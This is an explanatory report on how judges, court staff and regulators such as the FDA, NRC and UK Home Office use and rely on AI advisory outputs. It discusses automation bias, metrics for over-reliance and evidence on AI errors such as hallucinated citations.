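# How courts and regulators rely on AI advice, and how that advice should be presented

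## What counts as AI advice, and when is relying on it a mistake?

Judges, court staff and regulators now use AI output in some of their work. One long-established example is the risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to do something such as miss a court date or commit another offence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the criminal courts, lists other uses, some of them still proposals: sorting incoming cases, searching for legal sources, summarising documents, transcribing hearings, evaluating evidence and assembling documents. The review adds that, in practice, a person still makes the final decision on bail, release or prison.

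An advisory output is anything an AI system produces for an official who keeps the power to decide. The decision-maker is the judge, regulator or other official whom the law holds responsible for the result. An accurate system does not guarantee good decisions, because the decision-maker may accept an output that is wrong or reject one that is right.

### Five kinds of output

Advisory outputs differ in how much of the decision they leave to the reader. Suppose a judge must decide whether a man charged with burglary stays in jail until his trial. She might receive any of the following, starting with the one that leaves her the most to do:

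- A risk score, say 4 on a six-point scale for missing court. It answers one factual question. She still has to establish the other facts, read the law and weigh the man's liberty against the risk.
- A summary, two pages in place of an eighty-page file. It proposes no outcome, but it fixes which facts she will see unless she opens the file herself.
- A legal or technical analysis, such as a memo concluding that the statute permits detention on this charge. It answers one of the questions on which the outcome turns.
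- A recommendation: release, with weekly reporting to the police. Now the outcome is on the page, and she has to find the reasons for it or choose another.
- A draft decision, with the outcome and the reasons already written. She can sign it.

The order is approximate. A summary arguably belongs further down, because it can leave out a document without the judge knowing, whereas she can see a recommendation and disagree with it.

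### How a score and a text come about

A risk score starts from recorded facts about a person, such as age, charges and criminal history. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known American instrument, uses nine such factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its developers appear to have estimated the weight of each factor by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A model of this type yields a probability, and somebody has to decide which probabilities belong in which category, such as whether a 35% chance of reoffending is "high". A lower threshold labels more people high-risk who would not have reoffended, while a higher one misses more people who would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical, so even the barest score contains a value judgment.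 Facts outside the recorded inputs have no effect on the score. A judge may notice real remorse, but she may also be swayed by the defendant's demeanour or her own fatigue, which are poor guides to what he will do.

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, summarises and drafts. Training adjusts its internal parameters until it predicts well how a text continues. In use, it builds an answer piece by piece from such predictions, not from a fixed list of weighted factors. Systems for legal work often add retrieval, a search step that selects passages from a case file or a legal database, typically those closest in wording or meaning to the question. The model receives these passages along with the question. If the search misses the decisive passage, the answer will usually lack it. Even if the search finds it, the model may misreport it or produce a hallucination,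 which is invented content that looks real, such as a non-existent case.

The two kinds of error need different checks. A reader can compare a sentence in a summary with the page it came from. A 35% probability that the man will miss court cannot be checked against a source in this way, and his later appearance would not prove it wrong. It can only be tested over many cases, by counting whether about 35% of people with that score miss court.

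### Too much reliance and too little

Reliance means letting advice change or replace the judgment one would otherwise have made. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A survey in which judges report little faith in a risk score therefore does not show whether they rely on it.

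Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice in a case one would have decided correctly without it. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice and deciding wrongly as a result. For a question with two possible answers, these are the outcomes when the decision-maker's first judgment and the advice differ:

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
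| right | wrong | right | correct override |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct reliance |

An override is a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. The table omits cases in which the first judgment and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from the result in those cases. For example, a judge who detains a defendant as the AI recommended may have already meant to do so and ignored the advice completely. Most experimenters deal with this by making participants commit to an answer before they see the advice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. A judge who sees the AI's score on opening the file leaves no record of what she would have decided without it.

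Researchers also use "over-reliance" more loosely. Ten of the 22 studies include every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the person would have been wrong anyway. Another ten include only cases where the person's first judgment differed from the advice. Rates of over-reliance from the two groups are not comparable, even when the experiments look alike.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates a weak form from a strong one. For example, a benefits officer shows the weak form if she follows an AI summary without opening the attached medical report that contradicts it, and the strong form if she reads the report and still follows the summary. The paper likens the weak form to negligence and calls the strong form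 deference, a transfer of trust to a system that has not earned it. A reminder to check the file might help with the weak form but not the strong one, because in the strong form the officer has already read the report.

On this account, an error counts as bias only if the contrary evidence was within the user's reach. The philosophers also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which seems right, because when an official has four minutes per file, the problem is staffing. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier research in which the bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, which is one reason it matters where an output falls in the list of five.

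People also rely on AI advice too little. Psychologists have documented algorithm aversion, in which users discount a system after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms them. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes selective adherence, in which officials follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype they hold about the person whose case they are deciding. An office's average rate of reliance could look appropriate even if its officials do this.

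### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Relying on an automated aid can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The distinction comes from aviation research, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it directly in *Does automation bias decision-making?*

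*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator, watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

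The aided students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors well. The aid improved performance overall, with the aided group responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. It helped on the many events it got right but introduced errors on the few it got wrong.

Professionals were susceptible too. Airline pilots in a related simulation received a false engine-fire warning after being reminded that five other indicators of fire were available. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they said on a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning was not enough by itself.

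Training also affects the two kinds of error differently. In a second experiment, Skitka found that explaining both kinds to students reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. An order to verify every instruction had no reliable effect on either.

In legal work, an error of commission might be a clerk copying a misstated deadline from an AI memo when the statute is at hand to check. An error of omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page prompts a doubt. For example, a summary of an asylum file leaves out a doctor's letter, and the official, seeing no mention of illness, does not look for one. A tool that flags suspicious tax returns carries the same risk for every return it does not flag.

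### Measuring the result

For decisions with two possible answers, three numbers determine how often an assisted decision-maker is right. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is correct, *c* the rate at which the decision-maker follows correct advice, and *w* the rate at which she follows wrong advice. Accuracy is then

$$A = p \times c + (1 - p) \times (1 - w)$$

The first term covers correct advice that she follows, and the second covers wrong advice that she rejects. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one.

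Suppose there are 1,000 cases, with *p* = 0.90, *c* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.60. The advice is correct in 900 cases, and she follows it in 855 of them. It is wrong in 100, and she rejects it in 40 of those. She therefore makes 895 correct decisions, so *A* = 0.895. If she had always followed the advice, she would have been right 900 times. Her scrutiny makes her slightly less accurate because she catches 40 of the system's errors but adds 45 of her own. If *w* falls to 0.20 while *p* and *c* stay the same, she rejects 80 of the 100 wrong outputs, and *A* rises to 0.935.

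An agency that monitors its staff will often know none of these rates, but it can easily count agreement, the share of cases in which the decision matches the advice. In the first example, agreement is 855 plus 60 out of 1,000 cases, or 91.5%. That looks reasonable for a system that is right 90% of the time, but it doesn't show that she accepts most of the wrong advice. A colleague who followed all 900 correct outputs and only 15 of the wrong ones would also agree 91.5% of the time, but would be right in 98.5% of cases. Another who accepted every wrong output and rejected 85 correct ones would have the same agreement rate and be right in only 81.5%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a wider range, in which a system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow its advice two-thirds of the time. Their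 accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%), but mostly because it accepted more advice, both correct (77.4% against 67.8%) and wrong (64.6% against 56.2%). Either group would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting all of it. The difference on wrong advice is less certain than the difference on correct advice, because across all four groups in the experiment it could be due to chance. An evaluation therefore has to report *c* and *w* separately, as *Supporting Calibrated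 Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends.

The formula has limits that matter in law. It treats a wrongful detention and a wrongful release as equal errors. It also needs an agreed right answer, which legal opinions often lack, unlike questions such as whether a defendant came to court. Finally, *w* includes cases that the decision-maker would have got wrong without the advice, so measuring over-reliance in the strict sense still requires a record of her judgment before she saw it.

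Fines, damages and sentences are quantities, and for these researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final figure} - \text{first figure}}{\text{advised figure} - \text{first figure}}$$

If a regulator has a fine of €100,000 in mind, sees a suggestion of €180,000 and settles on €140,000, she has moved half the distance to the suggestion, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first figure, and 1 means that she adopted the suggestion. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first figure. For example, if she had started at €100,000, seen a suggestion of €101,000 and settled on €105,000, the result would be a nearly meaningless weight of 5.

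*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37% of the way towards the advice when they had no particular hint about the adviser's quality, 48% when the adviser's description suggested high quality, and 32% even when it suggested low quality. This measures how far people moved, not whether they should have, so it too needs to be measured separately for good and bad advice.

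### Why officials are a special case

When a judge or regulator relies too much on AI advice, the harm falls on someone who did not choose the tool and cannot take the case to a different authority, whereas a car buyer who overpays on bad advice loses his own money. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write that governments count on officials to catch the errors and biases of algorithms. They also describe a "moral buffer", a weaker sense of personal responsibility that comes from the impression that the machine is in charge. If the official who is supposed to catch errors feels less responsible, there may be no other check before the decision takes effect.

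Officials must usually give reasons for their decisions, and other bodies can review those decisions. Both safeguards should expose bad reliance on AI, but an AI-drafted decision comes with its reasons already written, so they do not show whether the official thought the case through or merely signed. An appeal can correct an error only if somebody notices it, which is difficult for a party who does not know that an AI system contributed to the decision.

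Judicial review also changes what counts as a mistake. If an official signs a correct draft without reading it, her decision counts as a right answer in the formula above. But a court may still set it aside if the law required her to exercise her own judgment and she did not.

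## What do judges and courts use AI for?

Judges mostly report using AI for legal research and reviewing case documents, and few report using it to draft the decisions they sign. The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges conducted in December 2025. The researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied.

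About 62% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only about 22% did so weekly or daily. The survey also asked what they used AI for, and 110 judges answered:

| Use | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in a case, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
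| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure represents two judges, and it is unclear what they meant. In answer to the same question, 51% said they did not use AI in their work at all. Fifteen of these judges had just reported using one of the listed tools, so even the headline figure depends on how the question is asked.

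The response rate of 22.3% is a bigger problem. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that covers only chance in which judges were sampled, not the possibility that judges who use AI were more or less willing to answer. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the survey where the true share falls between them. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts.

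Judges also set the rules on AI for their clerks and other staff. A third permit its use in chambers (7.4% also encourage it), 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban and 24.1% have no official policy. These labels don't fully describe what judges allow. One judge who formally prohibits AI lets clerks do legal research with Westlaw's AI, while another who encourages AI forbids staff to use it to write any part of an order or opinion. Several judges did not know whether their staff used AI.

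### Getting through the record

The tasks below are ordered roughly by how much they influence the outcome, from least to most. In principle, a judge checks the AI's output in every task, but how well the judge can do so depends on the task. In England and Wales, a judicial position statement of October 2026 requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

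The UK government is trialling a tool that transcribes speech for judges' case notes in the immigration and asylum tribunals, according to its press release *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026). A judge can correct the transcript from memory, or from a recording if there is one. One federal judge listed translation among the ways staff use AI. Translations are harder to check because a judge who needs one usually can't read the original.

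*Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who also co-wrote the Northwestern survey, routinely uses AI to prepare timelines. He gives the court filings to an AI tool, then reviews the chronology and list of the parties' claims it produces. His clerks would otherwise spend half an hour to an hour on the chronology.

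Rodriguez also uses AI to search documents. When a party asks him to resolve a case before trial, the request may come with volumes of witness testimony. In an age discrimination case, he would upload everything and ask the tool for any statements that appear discriminatory. He can check each passage it returns against the transcript, but that won't reveal passages the tool missed.

In a demonstration described in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked an AI agent, a model that can search and run software by itself, whether a US agency had adequately answered objections to its repeal of some environmental regulations. The public had sent in 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the agent downloaded more than 500,000 words of them and produced a memo with quotations and precise citations. Ho and Martin discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had taken just the top ten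 results of each search, a gap that a judge who read only the memo would have had little reason to suspect.

Summaries are the hardest of these outputs to check, because checking one means reading the original, which the summary was meant to spare the judge. One judge in the survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. The United Arab Emirates' justice ministry claims that its system cuts the analysis of a case file from as much as 18 working days to two hours, according to Gulf News' *UAE Justice Ministry to launch AI platform to cut case processing time*. The ministry's figure does not show how long a judge needs to check the result.

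### Legal research and preparation for hearings

Judges use AI for legal research, typing a question and receiving an answer with citations. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge whom Wu interviewed, asks for the controlling California authorities on a subject. Most such tools link to the cases they cite, so the judge or a clerk can confirm within seconds that a case exists. They have to read the case to check that it supports the stated point, and there may be no time for that when the question comes up during a hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, has used AI in that situation.

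The judges in the survey preferred AI built into legal research services to general chatbots; 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. These services search real legal databases, so the preference makes sense if the main worry is invented cases. But a 2024 Stanford study that Ho co-wrote found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal products. The vendors told Wu that their tools have improved significantly since then, but Ho and Martin are not convinced. In August 2026 they asked Westlaw's tool and Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, to compare ten states' laws on open government meetings. Westlaw's tool analysed a pension funding statute for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee. Claude also made mistakes, but its answer was substantially better on at least seven of the ten states. This was one task, chosen by two scholars who want courts to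 have access to general-purpose models, so it gives courts a reason to run their own comparisons but supports little beyond that.

AI looks strong at searching an enormous text for every instance of something. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court listed, in a 43-page appendix, federal offices whose heads a president could remove only for cause. Ho and Martin gave the same task to a statutory search system from Stanford's RegLab. In under an hour, it found 93% of the offices on Breyer's list and at least eight more that plausibly belonged there. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade after the dissent.

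Judges also use AI to test arguments before a hearing. Rodriguez asks it for questions to put to a lawyer and for weaknesses in a plaintiff's case. Ho and Martin tried both sides of this exercise with the briefs and precedents from *TikTok v. Garland*, a free speech case in a federal appeals court. In the role of the government's lawyer, the model immediately produced arguments that the real lawyer had made only after a judge pressed him. But when a question misstated an important precedent, the model did not correct the error and based its answer on it.

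The model's questions for the judges were plausible enough that a conference audience could not agree on which of two questions was real. However, the model divided its questions among the issues in proportion to the space each took up in the briefs. Judges often use a hearing to probe what the parties have avoided, but a judge who relied on the model's list would tend to follow the parties' choice of issues. Nobody can check a list of questions against a source, so the safeguard is for the judge to write her own questions first.

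### The ordinary meaning of words

When a statute or contract leaves a word undefined, American courts often give it its ordinary meaning. They usually consult dictionaries, past cases and their own sense of the language. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Atlanta, proposed adding language models to these sources in a separate opinion in 2024, in an insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He reasoned that a model learns from a vast amount of everyday writing, so its answers may reflect how people use a word in context, which a dictionary entry often fails to capture. A judge would give the model the phrase and a question about it, get back a definition or a yes or no, and weigh that answer against the other sources.

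The evidence on using language models to interpret legal phrases is mixed. Ho and Martin cite an experiment in which models did about as well as judges at predicting the consensus meaning of phrases from real cases, but also research in which small changes to the wording of the question changed the model's answer. This is a serious problem for courts because a lawyer, or a judge with a preferred result, could rephrase the question until the model gave the answer they wanted. Asking several models the same question in many wordings, and publishing all the answers, would make this harder to hide.

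Even a stable answer might not reflect how the public speaks. A company decides which texts its model learns from and how to adjust the model afterwards, and it usually discloses little of this. Ho and Martin give the example of ChatGPT's overuse of the word "delve", which they trace to training data from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common. They worry that judges who treat a model as a neutral measure of meaning would give its developer some influence over the law. Newsom's proposal is more modest, since it treats the model as only one source among several. But the model adds most when the other sources disagree, which is also when a skewed answer could decide the outcome.

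### Drafting orders

An AI draft has less influence on the outcome if the judge has already decided. Rodriguez sometimes has AI write a ruling, but only after he has reached his judgment and in an area of law he knows well. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023 and said he already knew the answer. Rozenberg, in *Judging AI*, reports that Birss now also uses Microsoft's Copilot to check his finished judgments for internal inconsistencies, and that he does not always agree with what it finds. Other judges use AI to suggest edits for an anonymised version of a judgment, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

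In a pilot at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, judges could receive AI-written drafts before they have made a decision. The pilot began in February 2026 with six civil judges and their research attorneys, and is due to last a year. The tool, from the start-up Learned Hand, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It takes in hundreds of pages of filings and produces research memos, summaries of motions and draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge may issue before the hearing so the parties know what they have to argue against.

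The extent of the pilot's use in live cases is disputed. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, an investigation based partly on public records, quotes a court spokesperson as saying that testing uses motions the court has already decided. But the contract, worth about $314,000, allows tests on live cases, and the court refused to say whether litigants know of any such tests. The court's policy requires disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who edits an AI draft does not have to mention it.

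The contract also includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. Two judges told CalMatters that colleagues had suggested it could help with petitions from prisoners who allege racial bias in their conviction or sentence. One feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court replied that the contract permits this use but that it has not begun. The court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks, but it has not explained how it will measure them. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it has published no results. In Riverside County, also in southern California, attorneys testing the same tool use it mainly for research memos and do not draft tentative rulings with it.

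### Proposing a result

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that handles disputes outside the courts, gives AI a larger role. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. This order is the reverse of Rodriguez's practice. The parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator, whereas litigants in court can't choose whether a judge uses AI.

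Other systems operate across a whole court. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has a tool called Victor that sorts incoming appeals by legal theme, which helps staff identify those that raise an issue of general importance. In December 2024 the court added MARIA, a language-model tool that drafts summaries and case reports for the justices' offices to revise. Neither tool decides appeals, though Victor's sorting can influence which ones get a full hearing.

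A court in Shenzhen, China, uses a language model at 85 steps of its procedure in almost all civil and commercial cases, according to *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The number of steps doesn't measure how often the model affects a result. The paper also notes concerns about over-reliance and unclear responsibility there. Ho and Martin report that South Korea's Supreme Court is developing a model for sentencing at a cost of more than $7 million.

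### Why courts adopt these tools

Courts usually turn to AI because of their workload. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, has a backlog of more than 80,000 cases, according to Police Professional's *AI to play bigger role in efforts to tackle court delays* (2026). In June 2026 the UK government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, to help with research and case analysis. Its press release describes them as support for "legal professionals and staff". The government promises judges a separate tool that finds cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings. The assistants were "yet to be developed" at the time, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026), and the government wants to test them in controlled settings before any use in court. No one appears to have announced since then that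 these tests have started.

Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, told Wu that filings keep increasing and that starting from an AI draft always takes less time than starting from nothing. Some judges have no team of clerks to do the research. These are reasonable motives, but the time savings that courts and vendors report come mostly from producing documents. The court gains little if a judge needs an hour to verify an AI-written chronology that a clerk could have written in an hour. If she skips the verification, the court saves time but loses the safeguard against errors.

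### The case for abstaining

Some judges think the risk is not worth taking. In a 2025 case, the South African judge E. Bezuidenhout tried ChatGPT after a party cited authorities that the court could not find. ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that one of them existed and was relevant. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that she called relying on AI for legal research "irresponsible and downright unprofessional". Her test used an early-2025 chatbot, so it is weak evidence about current tools. But two American federal judges have also had to correct filings after their staff's use of AI introduced invented citations and quotations.

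Some objections would remain even if the models improved. Several judges in the Northwestern survey feared that clerks who get easy answers will never learn to research and reason, and one insisted that nothing can replace reading what the litigants submit. On this view, a judge comes to understand a case by working through the file, so even an accurate summary could leave her understanding it less well. Confidentiality is also at risk, because a judge's questions to a chatbot reveal her thinking before she rules. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company with a case before her might hold a record of those questions.

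Ho and Martin nevertheless oppose a ban. They point out that a clerk could still open a chatbot on a personal phone, and that search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page. They also argue that litigants will keep using AI, and that judges who have never tried it will struggle to assess what it produces. They propose a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could compare models and study their failures. This would help judges learn to assess AI, but it doesn't show that they should use it in pending cases. A court could let its judges experiment on closed cases and keep AI out of pending ones until it has the results.

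## What do regulators and agencies use AI for?

Regulators use AI much as courts do, to search, summarise and draft. But regulators often work without an opposing party. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers have a strong incentive to point out mistakes. When a company applies to sell a drug or build a reactor, usually no one argues against the application, so the agency's staff must find what is wrong or missing.

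### From application to decision

A company that wants to run its reactor at higher power in the United States needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Slides from the NRC show the usual process. The company meets the staff before it applies. Once it applies, the staff check whether the application is complete enough to review. They begin a detailed technical review, draft a safety evaluation with gaps in it, and ask the company for the missing information. The company supplements its application, and the staff finish the evaluation.

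AI advice could enter at any of these stages, and again when the agency decides which sites to inspect:

| Stage | What AI can supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | A list of missing parts | NRC, planned for 2026 |
| Search of past decisions | Passages from earlier files | NRC, in use |
| Summary | A short version of studies or submissions | Food and Drug Administration, in use |
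| Technical review | An assessment of published evidence | Food and Drug Administration, in toxicology |
| Questions to the applicant | Exchanges between AI agents on each side | Proposed for the NRC |
| Draft findings | Text for staff to revise | Food and Drug Administration, general drafting |
| Inspection priorities | A list of low-risk sites | Food and Drug Administration, pilot |

An omission at an early stage can affect every later stage. For example, if a search misses an earlier application that had problems with the same valve, the reviewer may never ask about the valve.

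### Elsa and HALO at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and regulates food safety, gave its staff a language-model tool called Elsa in June 2025. Elsa 4.0, announced in May 2026, can generate documents, analyse and chart data, read scanned text, search large collections of documents and run custom AI agents, according to *FDA Launches Elsa 4.0, Consolidates Data Systems Into New HALO Platform* (Smith, 2026).

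HALO, short for Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data, combines more than 40 of the FDA's application and submission systems. The agency is connecting it to Elsa so that staff can query its data without first uploading files. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, expects Elsa to become "the main entrée into the FDA's systems and data".

At a 2026 conference, officials described how staff use these tools, according to an account published by the law firm Skadden. Reviewers use Elsa to gather material from guidance, regulatory history and submissions, to review scientific literature, and to summarise and draft. Toxicology staff use AI to help assess a substance's toxicity from published papers. Other staff use it to sort public comments and to redact confidential business information before releasing documents.

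The officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information, which limits the possible gain. If AI eliminated that time, a reviewer could handle twice as many files. If AI halved it, she could handle a third more, though time spent checking the output would reduce that gain.

They also reported that AI-assisted redaction is 98% accurate. This is the agency's own figure, and it combines missed redactions, which can reveal trade secrets, with unnecessary ones, which withhold information from the public. If accuracy is measured per passage, a release with 5,000 passages would contain about 100 mistakes.

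Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, said an AI tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing the quality of any of them. The three could be the only well-designed studies. He also said that outputs can vary from one query to the next, so two reviewers might start from different accounts of the same literature.

The FDA's safeguards include an audit trail from Elsa's connection to agency data, which lets a reviewer trace an answer to its source, and a testing framework called REN Bench, which compares model outputs with the agency's own datasets. FDA employees told journalists that an early version of Elsa had cited invented studies. Tracing can expose an invented or misreported study, but it can't reveal one that the search missed.

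HALO might also lead FDA staff to break the rule against using one company's application to inform the review of another's. Skadden points out that the clumsiness of the old systems helped keep applications apart, and that staff might now combine them inadvertently. Officials answer that Elsa does not train on companies' data, but it could still retrieve a competitor's file and use it in an answer. The agency also controls access between its centres, though this alone would not separate two rival applications at the same centre.

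The FDA is testing AI in inspections to find patterns that suggest fraud or adulteration in shrimp. Another pilot uses AI to pick low-risk facilities for a one-day inspection. If the tool wrongly rates a facility as low-risk, the short visit is less likely to find the problem, and a clean report will seem to confirm the rating. The agency could detect such errors by fully inspecting a random sample of the facilities that the tool rates as low-risk.

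Official statements do not fully describe how agencies use AI. The FDA has said that it does not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but officials at the conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about promotional material.

### Are nuclear reviews faster because of AI?

The NRC launched an internal chatbot called SimplifAI in August 2025. It uses an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Versions called Companions serve project managers and technical reviewers. Each has standing instructions, a chosen set of documents and ready-made prompts. Limiting the documents should keep irrelevant material out of the answers, but a reviewer who relies on a Companion also depends on whoever chose its documents.

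The agency's public inventory of AI uses had only four entries in March 2026. Basia Sall, its chief data officer, told FedScoop that each entry covers several uses and that most were still pilots. The plans for 2026 that Flanders and Sall (2025), in *NRC's AI Journey*, presented included AI for completeness checks, licensing and inspections, and a trial of AI agents. (Under a presidential order of September 2026, NRC web pages have begun to call AI "super intelligence". The technology is the same.)

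In June 2026 Sall said that AI was shortening nuclear licensing reviews, and the headline of Graham (2026) put the reduction at months (*Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Reviews have certainly become faster. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* shows that the construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor took 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, and the permit for Kairos Power's Hermes 2 took 10 instead of 14.

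The timing doesn't fit AI as the main cause. The NRC also issued Kairos's first Hermes permit three months early, in December 2023, well before SimplifAI existed. The agency's shorter review schedules also took effect before SimplifAI launched, on 23 May 2025, according to an earlier version of the NRC page.

The NRC has offered other explanations. Its poster *Efficiency in Motion* (2026) credits audits, pre-application meetings, and a "graded approach" to the amount of review. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, chairman Ho Nieh credited the ADVANCE Act, which directed the agency to become more efficient, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell added that the staff could meet the faster schedules partly because they were reviewing applications more or less one at a time.

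Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, reported that in September the NRC's chief AI officer said the agency was still "exploring" AI in licensing, rulemaking and inspections. Congress's audit office, which has examined the agency's staffing, found it "too soon to assess" the streamlining, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that favours the reforms. AI may well have saved staff some hours, but to show that it saved months, the NRC would need to compare similar reviews done with and without it.

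Staff losses make the quality of those reviews harder to judge. The NRC inventory presents SimplifAI partly as a way to preserve institutional knowledge when people leave. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, 357 people left the agency and 72 joined, according to NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported that Crowell told senators the agency had lost its most experienced people. They are also the people most likely to notice a plausible but wrong answer, so the NRC may rely more on SimplifAI as it becomes less able to check the tool's answers.

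### AI summaries in asylum cases

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has compared staff who had AI tools with staff who did not. One tool summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches and summarises official information about conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives these details:

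| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes are 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that the comparison group took about 72 minutes. However, participants logged their own cases, and the Home Office chose available offices rather than a representative sample. More experienced or faster staff in one group could explain some of the difference.

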